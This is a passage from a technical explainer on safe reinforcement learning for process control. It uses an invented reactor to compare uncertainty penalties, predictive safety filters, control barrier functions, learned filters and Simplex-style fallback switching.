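Depeweg and colleagues attribute the turbine result to wind turbulence, which strongly affects the average cost in the noisy states, so avoiding noise also avoids losses. In the Industrial Benchmark, much of the noise is measurement error on the consumption reading. This error does not harm the machine, but it grows with consumption, so a policy that avoids it may reduce consumption even where the extra wear adds more to the cost than the reduction saves. The small turbine dataset may be another reason for the turbine result, though the experiment did not test this. With so few records, the model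 may have classed some epistemic uncertainty as noise, and a penalty on noise would then have covered part of the epistemic risk as well.

An engineer could use this distinction to choose the weights, penalizing noise where it damages equipment or wastes energy. If the noise affects only the sensor reading, it makes more sense to use a better sensor or average over a longer period.

### The cost of caution

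All these methods keep a policy near its records, so the quality of the records limits what it can achieve. In the MOOSE experiments, Swazinna and colleagues measured this on the Industrial Benchmark. They generated 100,000 records with a bad, a mediocre or a well-optimised policy and replaced a share of its actions with random ones. The table shows the 10th percentile of the trained policies' returns, which they prefer to the average because an operator with only offline data cannot reliably pick the best of several trained policies. Values closer to zero are better.

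| Share of random actions | Bad old policy | Mediocre old policy | Optimised old policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −322.4 | −83.0 | −59.7 |
| 20% | −125.9 | −77.1 | −60.4 |
| 40% | −108.6 | −75.1 | −60.8 |
| 60% | −90.3 | −70.5 | −62.1 |
| 80% | −73.3 | −68.7 | −62.7 |

MOOSE outperformed the model-free algorithms on 14 of the 16 datasets, but it did poorly with data from a bad policy that never varied its actions. Taking random actions in a fifth of the steps removed more than half of the loss. Where the old policy was already good, random actions slightly reduced performance. Offline learning is therefore difficult for a plant that has run steadily but rather poorly for years, even if it has a large archive of data.

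Kidambi and colleagues construct problems in which the best policy visits states and actions missing from the recorded data. They prove that every method that learns from that data alone must lose some return on these problems. Their algorithm, MOReL, comes close to the smallest possible loss in such cases.

A learned model can sometimes predict correctly beyond its records, and Yu and colleagues count that as a strength. They used records of a simulated cheetah running to train a policy to make it jump as well. Under the reward for this new task, the best recorded run scored 1,809 and MOPO's policy averaged 4,017. A failed jump in a simulator does no harm, but a policy that goes beyond the records in the same way could take the reactor into its critical range.

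### Learning over several deployments

Running a policy on the plant produces new records, which can widen the region where the next model is reliable. But a cautious policy mostly produces records similar to the existing ones. *Iterative Batch Reinforcement Learning via Safe Diversified Model-based Policy Search* (Najib, Depeweg and Swazinna, 2024) describes a method designed at Siemens to add variety within limits. It trains ten policies on the existing records, runs each on the system for 200 steps, adds the new data to those records and repeats the process.

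To make the policies differ, the program rewards the average distance between the simulated trajectories of the two most similar policies. If it rewarded the average distance over all pairs, one unusual policy could raise that average while the other nine stayed alike. One of the ten policies is not trained to differ from the others, and only its cost counts in the results.

Najib and colleagues describe several ways to set the limits. A weighted penalty for departing from past behaviour is standard, but they consider it odd to trade safety against performance where safety is critical. Their soft constraint penalises an action only when $\ell$, its plausibility under past behaviour on a scale from 0 to 1, falls below a chosen threshold $\delta$. The penalty is proportional to $\max(\delta - \ell, 0)$. They also describe a hard constraint, which rescales every action so that the next state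 stays within fixed bounds. For example, if the velocity limit is 70 and the current velocity is 69.5, the range of permitted changes shrinks from $[-1, 1]$ to $[-1, 0.5]$.

They tested the hard constraint with bounds of 30 and 70 on the three settings of the Industrial Benchmark, and the soft constraint with records from a policy that steered all three towards 50. The table gives the average cost (lower is better).

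| | Hard limits | Hard limits, varied policies | Soft limits | Soft limits, varied policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial data | 216.5 | 216.5 | 234.0 | 234.0 |
| Round 1 | 203.5 | 204.3 | 199.8 | 198.7 |
| Round 2 | 194.0 | 190.6 | 197.4 | 197.0 |
| Round 3 | 189.2 | 186.5 | 196.8 | 194.0 |
| Round 4 | 188.9 | 182.7 | not run | not run |

Repeated deployment clearly helped under hard limits, where costs kept falling after the first round even without the search for variety. The benefit of variety is less certain. The final difference in cost between training with and without it is 6.2 under hard limits, with standard errors of 4.8 and 1.2, and 2.8 under soft limits, with standard errors of 15.2 and 1.4. Varied policies gave steadier results in the last round and, under hard limits, made the model's cost predictions more realistic. The table leaves out the costs of running the other nine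 policies, which a plant operator would also incur.

"Safe" has a narrow meaning in this experiment. Hard limits of this kind need a known linear relationship between the action and the quantity being limited, which exists for a valve position but not for a reactor's temperature. The soft limits also loosen over time, because once varied policies have tried an action, it becomes part of past behaviour and the next policy may go a little further. Najib and colleagues note that the criterion loses influence over the rounds in this way. On the reactor, the vessel could move from 100 °C towards 112 °C in small steps, each plausible given the records from the step before. To prevent this, an engineer would need to set an outer limit from the heat balance before the first round.

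### Rare catastrophes

A penalty on average risk gives weak protection against a rare catastrophe, as the criterion of Depeweg and colleagues shows. Suppose that at a certain step a policy has a one in 10,000 chance of a disaster that costs 10,000, and otherwise adds no cost. Its expected cost is 1 and the standard deviation is 100. A second policy that costs 101 half the time and saves 99 the other half has the same mean and standard deviation. The criterion therefore scores a harmless fluctuation the same as a small chance of losing the plant.

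The program can also penalise the disaster only when it appears in a rollout. As in forecasting, an event this rare is usually absent from the rollouts, and the estimated risk is then zero. If a single disaster appears among 1,250 rollouts, the number used for the Industrial Benchmark, the estimated standard deviation jumps to 283. Averaging only the worst 1% of outcomes would focus the risk estimate on bad outcomes, but it would still miss a disaster that is absent from the sample.

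MOPO's penalty has a similar weakness because it adds up uncertainty along the whole path. A policy that keeps the model slightly uncertain for 100 minutes can receive the same total penalty as one that makes it very uncertain for a single minute, though only the second may be putting the vessel at risk. MOReL stops the rollout at that minute if the networks disagree there. If the networks have all learned the same mistake, or if the model omits the hazard, the uncertainty penalty is zero whatever its weight.

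The backward reasoning of Hans and colleagues and the probability limit of Bloor and colleagues are better suited to such hazards, because good outcomes cannot offset a disaster in either method. Both still need a model that represents the hazard and rollouts that start close enough to reach it.

Training under any of these criteria only influences which actions the policy tends to choose. The trained network returns a valve setting for every temperature, even temperatures at which every training rollout would have ended. A burst of hot feed can push the vessel to 110 °C even if the policy's own actions would never have taken it there, and the policy has not been trained to act at that temperature.

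## How does a safety filter correct an unsafe action?

Training cannot prepare the reactor's policy for every state that a burst of hot feed might produce, so a *safety filter* checks each action before it reaches the valve. The filter passes on safe actions unchanged and replaces an unsafe action with the most similar safe one. An engineer can add such a filter to any policy, however it was trained. But most filters check actions with a model of the plant, and if the model is wrong, the filter can let a dangerous action through.

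### The nearest action with a safe plan

A *predictive safety filter* uses the methods of model predictive control for a different purpose. An ordinary MPC controller looks for the cheapest sequence of actions, whereas the filter looks for one whose first action is as close as possible to the policy's proposal, $a_t$. Gronauer, Haider and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification*, trace the idea to Wabersich and Zeilinger, who proposed it in 2018 for linear systems and later extended it to nonlinear ones. Over a horizon of $N$ steps, the filter solves

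$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \|a_t-u_0\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad z_0=s_t,\ \ z_{n+1}=\hat f(z_n,u_n),\ \ z_n\in\mathbb{S},\ \ u_n\in\mathbb{A},\ \ z_N\in\mathbb{T}.$$

The $u_n$ are the planned actions, and the $z_n$ are the states that the model $\hat f$ predicts. The set $\mathbb{S}$ contains the permitted states, and $\mathbb{A}$ the possible actions. $\mathbb{T}$ is the *terminal set*, a region where a known controller can hold the plant indefinitely.

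In the invented reactor, the permitted states are those up to 112 °C, and the terminal set is the range from 90 to 100 °C, where the existing controller has a long record. For simplicity, suppose a valve opening of $v$, between 0 and 1, changes the temperature by $4-6v$ °C per minute. Shutting the valve then adds 4 °C per minute, and opening it fully removes 2 °C. The filter plans three minutes ahead.

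Suppose the vessel is at 98 °C and the policy proposes to shut the valve. The temperature would reach 102 °C, but two minutes of full cooling would bring it back to 98 °C, so the filter allows the action. If the vessel is at 102 °C instead, shutting the valve would raise the temperature to 106 °C, and two minutes of full cooling would lower it only to 102 °C by the end of the plan. To return to 100 °C by then, the vessel must be at 104 °C or below after the first minute. This requires $v \ge 1/3$, so the filter opens the valve a third of the way.

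The objective depends only on the first action. The rest of the plan can be wasteful, such as two minutes of full cooling, because it only has to show that the plant can return to a safe state. A minute later, the policy proposes a new action and the filter makes a new plan, so in normal operation the plant never carries out the rest of the old one.

### Why the plan must end in a terminal set

Suppose an engineer left out the terminal set and gave the filter only the trip temperature of 120 °C as a limit. The vessel is at 115 °C, which is already beyond recovery. With the valve fully open, it warms by 1 °C in the next minute, and each later rise is a third larger than the one before, so the temperature reaches 116, 117.3 and then 119.1 °C. All three values are below 120 °C, so the filter would approve the three-minute plan, and the reactor would trip in the fourth minute.

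With the terminal set, no plan from 115 °C succeeds, so the filter would reject any earlier action that led there. The engineer would not have to work out the 112 °C limit in advance, as long as the model predicts the runaway correctly.

The terminal set also ensures that once the filter has found a valid plan, it can build another at every later step. Suppose the filter finds a plan at 12:00 that ends in the terminal set at 12:03. At 12:01 it can drop the first action, keep the other two and add one from the known controller, which holds the plant inside the set. The result is another valid three-minute plan, and the filter can repeat this every minute. This works only if the plant does exactly what the model predicted.

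The safety function of Hans and colleagues uses similar reasoning, but they learned it from data beforehand, while a predictive filter computes a way back to safety from the current state each time.

The filter can be too strict because it only accepts plans that reach the terminal set within the horizon. From 107 °C, three minutes of full cooling only bring the vessel down to 101 °C, which is still outside the set, so the filter finds no plan even though the vessel can still recover. A four-minute horizon would fix this, but it relies on a prediction one step further ahead.

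### From Gaussian processes to ensembles

A filter for a real plant has to allow for errors in its model. Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues used Gaussian processes to do this in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*. They split the plant's response into a known physical model and an unknown error, and the Gaussian processes learn only the error. For the reactor, the physical model could be the heat balance.

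Koller and colleagues' safety guarantee requires that, with high probability, the model's true error stays within a known multiple of the predicted standard deviation at every input the planner uses, throughout the system's operation. They acknowledge that nobody can ensure this for arbitrary functions, but it holds for functions that are as smooth as the kernel assumes. They also assume that an engineer can supply a backup controller and a region in which it is safe.

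In return, Koller and colleagues' guarantee covers the whole operating time, limiting the probability that a violation ever occurs. Many methods guarantee only that each step is safe with a certain probability, and the small risks add up. If every minute had an independent 0.1% chance of a violation, the chance of at least one in a day would be 76%.

One controller plans two trajectories that share the same first action. One trajectory carries out the task, and the other shows that the system can return to the safe region. Its designers chose this approach partly because a policy with a separate filter has no information about the limits. The policy may keep choosing actions that move the system towards a limit while the filter keeps correcting them, which could make a plant's valve swing back and forth. They tested the controller on a simulated pendulum and on a cart that balances a pole.

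Gaussian processes become slow with large datasets, so Gronauer and colleagues replaced them with a probabilistic ensemble of neural networks. Their method, X-MPSC, needs only records from a safe controller, which may perform poorly, and most plants have such records. It uses the ensemble to plan several bands of possible states and changes the policy's action if necessary to keep these bands within the limits. In experiments, it caused significantly fewer violations than reinforcement-learning methods that only penalise violations. Adding a rough physical model reduced the violations to zero in some cases.

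A planner can exploit a model's errors, just as training can, because it searches for any sequence of actions that the model predicts to be safe. In *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026) criticise X-MPSC for not preventing this. Its planned route back to the terminal set may pass through states absent from the networks' training data. UPSi, the filter they propose, rules out such plans.

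### Certainty and reachable sets in UPSi

UPSi requires the plan to stay within the certain set, where the model is reliable, in addition to keeping the plant safe. It measures certainty by the fraction of each random draw that Infoprop keeps, which was 0.93 for the reactor near 97 °C and 0.03 at 108 °C. Frauenknecht and colleagues average this fraction over all state variables and require the average to exceed a threshold.

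A plan can pass a threshold on average certainty even if one prediction is very uncertain. The paper's simulated drone has 12 state variables and a threshold of 0.9. If the model were certain about eleven variables and scored 0.03 on the twelfth, the average would be 0.92 and the plan would pass. An engineer who cares about one particular variable, such as a temperature, should set a separate threshold for it.

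The second part of UPSi handles noise using *reachable sets*. A reachable set contains every state the plant could be in after a given number of steps. The sets for successive steps form a tube around the central prediction, and the whole tube has to stay within the limits. Exact reachable sets are hard to compute, so UPSi encloses each one in an ellipsoid, which for a single variable is an interval.

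For the reactor, suppose that a deviation of 1 °C grows to 1.1 °C in a minute, because a warmer reaction gives off more heat. The process noise adds a variance of 0.25 at each step. The variance of the temperature is then

$$P_{n+1} = 1.1^2\,P_n + 0.25, \qquad P_0 = 0.$$

This gives 0.25, 0.55 and 0.92. A margin of two standard deviations lowers the limit for the central prediction to about 110.1 °C by the third minute. Frauenknecht and colleagues used this simplified tube in their filtering tests.

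Their theorem requires a wider margin because it assumes that the noise has a fixed bound, here two standard deviations (1 °C), and may push in the same direction every time. The widths then add up instead of the variances, so the margin grows from 1 °C to $1.1 \times 1 + 1 = 2.1$ °C and then to 3.3 °C.

| Minutes ahead | Variance | Margin, simplified tube (°C) | Highest central prediction (°C) | Margin, tube of the theorem (°C) | Highest central prediction (°C) |
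|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 1.0 | 111.0 | 1.0 | 111.0 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 1.5 | 110.5 | 2.1 | 109.9 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 1.9 | 110.1 | 3.3 | 108.7 |

The full method also adds an allowance for curvature, since it approximates the dynamics by a straight line around the central prediction.

The terminal set shrinks for the same reason. With the simplified tube, the plan must end at or below 98.1 °C instead of 100 °C. If $4-6v$ still describes the central prediction, the smallest permitted valve opening at 102 °C rises from 33% to 65%. If the horizon were ten minutes and the interval kept growing in the same way, it would be 10.4 °C wide at the end. The terminal set is only 10 °C wide, so the filter would never find a plan.

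The planner can keep the tube narrow by accounting for how the controller will react to deviations. If the vessel turns out warmer than planned, the controller opens the valve a little more. Suppose this reduces the growth factor from 1.1 to 0.8. The variance after three minutes falls from 0.92 to 0.51, and the margin from 1.9 to 1.4 °C. But the plan must leave the valve some room to move, so it cannot rely on full cooling from the start.

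Under the theorem, the real plant stays inside the tube if three main conditions hold. Inside the certain set, the networks must never underestimate the noise, and their average prediction must have negligible bias. The dynamics must also be smooth, with known limits on how quickly their slope and the noise can change. A separate theorem shows that, under further assumptions, a filter that starts with a valid plan will always find another. These assumptions include a safe initial controller and a model that only improves with more data.

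The condition on bias fails for the invented reactor at 115 °C, where all five networks wrongly predict that full cooling will work. Their certainty score is still 0.93, and the tube for the next minute runs from 112 to 114 °C, although the real vessel reaches 116 °C. If the only limit were 120 °C, UPSi could plan a route through 115 °C that relies on this ineffective cooling. A limit of 112 °C from the heat balance prevents this.

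Overestimating the noise does less harm here than when the certain set is used alone. If the networks predicted a noise variance of 25 at 108 °C, the certainty score would rise to 0.76 and pass a threshold of 0.7. But after one minute the tube would extend 10 °C either side of the prediction, so the filter would still reject the plan.

### How UPSi performed in tests

Frauenknecht and colleagues checked the full tube on a simulated cart with a pole. They predicted the reachable sets from one starting state, then simulated the real system 100,000 times, and all the trajectories stayed inside. With 95% confidence, the escape rate from that starting state is therefore below roughly 3 in 100,000. The test conditions were favourable, because the model had seen plenty of data and the noise bound and smoothness constants were known exactly. A plant engineer would have to estimate these constants,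 and the theorem does not hold if the estimates are too low.

The filtering tests used a simpler version of UPSi. It had the narrower tube, did not plan for the controller's reactions and required certainty only along the central prediction. It also used *soft constraints*, which let a plan break a limit but penalize it heavily for doing so. Frauenknecht and colleagues state that these changes break the formal guarantee, so the theorem does not cover the tests, though they are evidence for the general approach.

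The tests compared UPSi with X-MPSC while a policy learned three simulated tasks, with eight training runs per method. UPSi led to fewer violations than X-MPSC, especially on the cart and the drone. The policies earned about as much reward as they did without a filter.

| | Pendulum | Cart with pole | Drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| State variables | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| Training steps without a plan, UPSi | 0.04% | 0.75% | 0.42% |
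| Training steps without a plan, X-MPSC | 0.56% | 7.15% | 0.65% |
| Actions changed after training, UPSi | 11–52% | 46–96% | 81–100% |
| Actions changed after training, X-MPSC | 0–50% | 0–80% | 0–39% |
| Solving time, UPSi (s) | 0.04–0.10 | 0.27–1.68 | 10.0–25.8 |
| Solving time, X-MPSC (s) | 0.25–0.96 | 0.41–9.05 | 4.7–37.2 |

The ranges show the lowest and highest averages among the eight runs.

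UPSi changed at least 80% of the drone's actions. Frauenknecht and colleagues point out that many of these corrections may be tiny. Still, a filter that acts this often is effectively part of the controller, and engineers should test the two together.

Solving is slow, and only the pendulum's filter came close to real time. A drone cannot wait ten seconds for each action. The reactor needs one action a minute, so even a solving time of 26 seconds would fit, but it would take up almost half of that minute. Individual solutions can also take longer than the average, and a real plant may have far more than 12 state variables.

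An engineer should compare the tube's margins for each limit separately, because the share of predicted outcomes inside the ellipsoid is the chance that all variables stay within it at once. The drone's chosen ellipsoid contains only 40% of the predicted outcomes for its 12 variables together, but the margin for a limit on a single angle is 3.2 standard deviations, which covers about 99.9% of outcomes. The pendulum's ellipsoid contains 70% of outcomes, but its margin for a single variable is only about 1.6 standard deviations.

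Frauenknecht and colleagues found these settings by trying many combinations in the simulator. On a real plant, each bad combination could cause a violation, so the search would have to use a digital twin, a simulator built to match that plant.

### Control barrier functions

A *control barrier function* avoids planning by looking only one step ahead. An engineer chooses a function $h$ that is positive in safe states, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. The filter then permits only actions that satisfy

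$$h(s_{t+1}) \ge (1-\gamma)\,h(s_t),$$

where $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1 and sets how quickly the plant may approach the limit (it is unrelated to the discount factor). If $h$ starts positive and every action meets the condition, $h$ never becomes negative.

For the reactor, let $h = 112 - T$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, so that the temperature may rise each minute by at most half of the remaining distance to the limit. At 97 °C it may rise by 7.5 °C, which is more than the reactor can heat up in a minute, so the filter has no effect. At 106 °C it may rise by 3 °C, and the valve must be at least 17% open. The three-minute predictive filter would require full cooling at 106 °C because it must return the temperature to 100 °C. The barrier allows less cooling because it takes the 112 °C limit as given.

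The method therefore depends on choosing an $h$ that describes the point of no return. With $h = 120 - T$, the filter would accept the first two minutes of the runaway from 115 °C. It would not run out of permitted actions until 117.3 °C, which is five degrees too late. Finding a suitable function is the hard part of the problem, and Frauenknecht and colleagues note that this gets harder as the number of state variables grows.

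The calculation is fast if the system is *control-affine*, meaning that the next state changes linearly with the action, $s_{t+1} = f(s_t) + g(s_t)\,a_t$. With a suitable $h$, a computer can then find the nearest permitted action in well under a millisecond by solving a standard optimization problem.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation*, combine a barrier with conformal calibration. Their method, SafeCARL, starts from an inaccurate physical model and learns a control-affine correction. At each step it compares the predicted value of the barrier condition with the real one, and it uses these errors to set a margin $S$:

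$$h(s_{t+1}) \ge (1-\gamma)\,h(s_t) + S.$$

With a margin of 1.5 °C, the reactor at 106 °C is allowed to warm by at most 1.5 °C, and the valve must be at least 42% open. If the reactor keeps warming as fast as the rule allows, its temperature levels off at 109 °C.

The evaluation consisted of 100 simulated experiments on each of two machines. An experiment counted as safe only if the system never crossed the limit during training.

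| | Cart with pole | Quadrotor (drone) |
|---|---|---|
| Safe runs, barrier without margin | 19% | 0% |
| Safe runs, SafeCARL | 100% | 98% |
| Average lowest $h$, barrier without margin | −0.013 | −0.029 |
| Average lowest $h$, SafeCARL | 0.042 | 0.010 |
| Solving time, SafeCARL (ms) | 0.38 | 0.44 |

Far more runs were safe with the margin, but the violations without it were small. In these tests $h$ is 1 at the centre of the safe region and 0 at its edge, so without the margin the cart typically went just past the edge. A small margin was therefore enough, and the result is only weak evidence about large model errors.

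Zhou and colleagues set the permitted failure rate to 2% per step and describe the results as consistent with it, but a run contains many steps. The adaptive calibration also controls the share of misses only over a long period, which is weaker than limiting the risk at every step.

*CAPSULE* (Narava, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applies barriers to simulated robots without any physical model. It trains a control-affine ensemble on one million recorded transitions before the policy starts to act. The filter subtracts a multiple of the predicted noise from the predicted state before it checks the barrier. Another network learns to imitate the filter's past corrections, so the filter has less to correct over time.

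CAPSULE's margin has the same weakness as MOPO's penalty. It uses only the average of the noise levels that the ensemble's networks predict, so it may not widen where their predictions differ, although Narava and colleagues say that the ensemble accounts for epistemic uncertainty.

In tests with speed limits on three simulated robots (a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and a running cheetah), CAPSULE broke the limits less often than three methods that restrict only the expected amount of violation, and it earned comparable rewards. Violations still occurred, and they rose sharply for every method on the cheetah, whose runs continue after it falls over or exceeds the limit. The comparison included no predictive filter or other barrier method.

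### A learned filter

Both approaches need either a fast planner or a suitable barrier function, which are hard to obtain for a complex plant. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) presents Dyna-SAuR, a method that trains the filter itself by reinforcement learning. It needs some initial data and a definition of failure.

The learned filter is a second policy that outputs a restriction on actions instead of an action. For each state, it draws a straight boundary through the space of possible actions and permits only those on one side. If the main policy proposes an action on the wrong side, the program changes it to the nearest permitted action. The reactor has a single valve, so the restriction is one number. An output of 0.9 might mean the valve must be at least 90% open, while 0.1 would allow almost any setting.

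The filter trains entirely in rollouts of an uncertainty-aware model. It earns a reward of 1 for each step on which the plant is safe and the model's uncertainty is low. If either condition fails, the rollout ends with a penalty as large as the greatest possible return. A second, small penalty for strict boundaries keeps the filter from restricting actions more than necessary. Once the filter passes a test in the model, the main policy trains with the filter in place and collects new data. A new model then learns from all the data, the region where its uncertainty is low grows, and the next filter can be less strict.

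The filter's estimated return also gives a lower bound on the expected time to failure. With a discount factor of 0.99, an estimate of zero corresponds to an expected time of at least 69 steps. An operator could display this bound as a warning, but its reliability depends on the model and the learned estimate.

Eisele and colleagues report that Dyna-SAuR had at least 100 times fewer failures during training than established safe-learning methods on a cart with a pole and a two-legged walker. The result is promising because the walker is too complex for most classical filters. But Dyna-SAuR does not prove that a particular action is safe. Eisele and colleagues state that safety carries over to the real system only as far as the model is accurate throughout the certain set.

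A single boundary also cannot set both a minimum and a maximum opening for one valve. In some reactors, too much cooling can be dangerous because it slows the reaction and lets unreacted feed accumulate. A filter for such a reactor would need two boundaries.

| | UPSi | SafeCARL | CAPSULE | Dyna-SAuR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check on each action | plan over 9 to 15 steps | one step | one step | learned boundary |
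| Needed in advance | safe controller and its data | barrier function, rough physical model | barrier function, large dataset | initial data, definition of failure |
| Protection against ignorance | certain set | margin from past errors | none in the margin | certain set, during training |
| Formal guarantee | yes, but not for the version in the filtering tests | a per-step probability, if the calibration holds | only if the model and its noise estimate are right | none for the real system |

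No study compares all four methods on the same task. For a slow plant with a trusted controller, a predictive filter seems the best starting point, because an engineer can inspect each plan and see where it relies on the model. A barrier suits faster equipment, such as a pressure vessel with known limits, when engineers understand well which states the equipment cannot recover from.

### When no safe plan exists

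Sometimes a filter finds no permitted action. The plant may be beyond recovery, the tube may be too wide, or the model may be too uncertain about the states along the way. Or a plan may exist, but the solver stopped before finding it. The program may be unable to distinguish these cases, although they call for different responses.

In the tests of UPSi, such failures were rare, occurring in 0.42% of steps for the drone. At one decision a minute, the same rate would mean about six failures a day. A trained policy on a steady plant would probably cause fewer, since that rate was measured with a policy that was still exploring.

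When UPSi finds no valid plan, it continues with the last valid one. For example, if the filter found a plan at 12:00 and none at 12:01, it applies the second action of the 12:00 plan. This is reasonable because that plan led to the terminal set. But after several failures in a row, the plan runs out, and the tested version passes on the policy's own action without any check. Frauenknecht and colleagues chose this over switching to the original safe controller because the terminal set grows during training, and that controller may not work everywhere in the larger set.

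The larger terminal set may include unsafe states. To build it, the program stores states from which it found valid plans, removes outliers and draws a simple shape around the rest. This shape can include states that no plan started from. For example, the reactor may be safe at 104 °C with little reactant and at 96 °C with a lot, but this does not show that it is safe at 100 °C with a medium amount. On a plant, it would be safer to keep the original terminal set and accept a stricter filter.

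CAPSULE relaxes the limit instead. If no action satisfies the barrier condition, the filter permits a shortfall $\epsilon$ but penalizes it heavily to keep it as small as possible. This works for a robot that briefly exceeds a speed limit. In the reactor, a shortfall of 1 °C every minute, with $\gamma = 0.5$, would in theory let the temperature settle at 114 °C, but the real vessel would already be in thermal runaway.

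Dyna-SAuR never reports a failure, because its boundary always permits some actions. Even when the state is unrecoverable, the filter returns an action that looks as valid as any other. Zhou and colleagues do not describe what SafeCARL does when no action within the valve or motor limits meets its condition.

Now suppose the burst of hot feed has pushed the vessel from 97 to 110 °C. The networks have no data there and their predictions diverge, so UPSi finds no certain plan. The previous minute's plan was made for a vessel near 97 °C, and its next action may be an ordinary valve setting that is far too small. The right action is to open the valve fully, which requires no learned model. When UPSi finds no certain plan, a filter for this reactor should therefore hand control to a simple, trusted controller immediately, while full cooling can still bring the temperature down.

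## When should a fallback policy take over?

A trusted controller can save the reactor only if it takes over while full cooling still works. It has to take over before the vessel reaches 112 °C, when it is still uncertain whether the vessel would get that hot. Many takeovers will therefore be unnecessary, and how many a plant can tolerate depends largely on what the fallback policy does.

### The Simplex architecture

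The standard fallback design comes from the older problem of upgrading a factory's control software without stopping production. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a plant whose researchers had improved yield and quality on a pilot line, but the line manager refused the change because the last edit to the control code had brought the whole process down.

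Engineers usually protected such systems by running copies of a program on several computers and taking the majority output. Sha and colleagues point out that this gives no protection against design errors, since every copy contains them. It also makes upgrades pointless or dangerous. If one of three copies is new, the two old ones outvote it whenever its output differs, and if two are new and share a bug, the system fails. Three copies of a learned policy would have the same weakness.

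Their alternative, *Simplex*, combines components that behave differently but all meet the safety requirements. "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" (Sha, 2001), as summarised by Crenshaw (2008), describes a system that switches between a high-performance controller and a high-assurance one to get the features of the first and keep the safety of the second. In a plant with a learned policy, that policy is the high-performance controller, and a fallback policy is the high-assurance one, much like the backup policy of Hans and colleagues. Engineers then have to verify only the fallback policy and the switch, which are far simpler than a neural network.

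### The recoverable set

Let $\pi$ be the learned policy and $\pi_f$ the fallback policy. The *recoverable set* $\mathcal{R}$ contains every state from which $\pi_f$ can keep the plant within its safety limits from then on. The switch lets the learned policy act only if the plant is certain to stay in this set:

$$a_t = \begin{cases}\pi(s_t) & \text{if } F(s_t,\pi(s_t)) \subseteq \mathcal{R},\\ \pi_f(s_t) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

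Here $F(s,a)$ is the set of all states the plant could reach before the next check. A plant that starts in $\mathcal{R}$ never leaves it, because the condition keeps it there under the learned policy and the definition of $\mathcal{R}$ keeps it there under the fallback. This holds for any learned policy, provided the engineer has specified $F$ and $\mathcal{R}$ correctly.

For the invented reactor with full cooling as the fallback, the recoverable set ends at 112 °C. Suppose the system switches to the fallback at that temperature. At 12:00 the thermometer reads 111 °C, so the learned policy stays in control and shuts the valve. At 12:01 the vessel is at 115 °C and the system switches to full cooling. As shown earlier, this only delays the trip, which happens before 12:05.

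Working back from 112 °C gives a better threshold. The vessel can warm by 4 °C before the next check and by up to 1.3 °C more during the 20 seconds the valve takes to open, and process noise requires a further margin of 1 °C. The switch should therefore act at 105.7 °C. It can sometimes wait longer if it also checks the proposed action. At 108 °C, for example, it does not need to replace a learned policy that is already opening the valve fully.

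The recoverable set depends on the fallback policy. Suppose the fallback is an existing PID loop that opens the valve to one third in the first minute, two thirds in the second and fully in the third. Under the earlier rule that an opening of $v$ changes the temperature by $4-6v$ °C per minute, the vessel warms by 2 °C before it starts to cool. The recoverable set then ends at 110 °C, and the switching temperature also drops by 2 °C. Physical faults can shrink the set too, even when no software has failed. If fouling lowers the point of no return to 109 °C, a switch still set for 112 °C acts 3 °C too late.

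Sha and colleagues define a safety margin as the shortest distance between normal operating states and states that cause damage. If the trip counts as damage, the reactor's margin is 20 °C, from 100 to 120 °C, but only the first 12 °C are useful to the fallback.

### Four kinds of trigger

On a real plant nobody knows the recoverable set exactly, so engineers also use indirect signs that the learned policy should stop acting.

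| Trigger | Example in the reactor | Can miss | Can switch needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic uncertainty | networks disagree at 104 °C | an error that all networks share | in unfamiliar but safe states |
| Predicted limit violation | rollouts pass 112 °C | hazards missing from the model | when the model overestimates heating |
| Sensor anomaly | thermometer stuck at 97 °C while other readings change | a wrong reading that looks normal | when a reading is unusual but correct |
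| Solver failure | no three-minute plan from 107 °C | a plan that works only in a wrong model | when the solver runs out of time |

Of these triggers, a predicted limit violation is the most direct sign of danger, but it depends on the model being right. Epistemic uncertainty can indicate that the model may be wrong, but not whether the state is dangerous. Solver failure tends to come late, because by then the filter can no longer find a way back to a safe state. Combining the triggers reduces misses but causes more false alarms. If each of the four fires by mistake in 0.1% of minutes, together they may do so in up to 0.4%.

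### A threshold set from critical states

Zhang (2026), in *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, tested an uncertainty trigger on simulated distribution networks, the local grids that carry electricity to homes and businesses. A learned policy schedules generators, batteries and transformer settings hour by hour. It is model-free, so the uncertainty concerns the predicted return, not the next state. Several networks, called critics, each predict a whole probability distribution for the return of an action. With $B$ such predictions $P_b$ and their average $\bar P$, the uncertainty is

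$$u(s,a) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} W_2(P_b,\bar P)^2,$$

where the Wasserstein distance $W_2$ measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. If the predictions are bell curves, $u$ equals the variance of their means plus the variance of their standard deviations. Critics that agree on the average return but disagree about its spread therefore also raise the score.

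To set the threshold, Zhang compares the learned policy with a reference policy in states held out from training. A state counts as critical if the learned policy does much worse than the reference there, either in reward or in violations of the network's limits. This definition is broader than the reactor's, where a critical state can lead to damage. Zhang sets the threshold so that a chosen fraction $\epsilon$ of the critical states score below it. With 200 critical states and $\epsilon = 10\%$, about 20 score below the threshold and the other 180 trigger the fallback.

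Zhang's method controls misses in the calibration data but not false alarms. The earlier calculation for the certain set did the reverse because it used ordinary minutes. Zhang's method also needs examples of critical states, which are rare in a well-run plant but can come from a simulator.

The fallback policy solves an optimisation problem to find the cheapest settings for the current period that respect the limits in a simplified model of the network. On a network with 907 connection points and 286 adjustable quantities, setting $\epsilon$ to 10% led to a fallback in 75.8% of held-out episodes. This removed 94.0% of the extra constraint cost in critical states and 90.7% of the lost reward. With $\epsilon$ at 20%, the fallback was used in 61.5% of episodes and removed 88.0% of the extra constraint cost.

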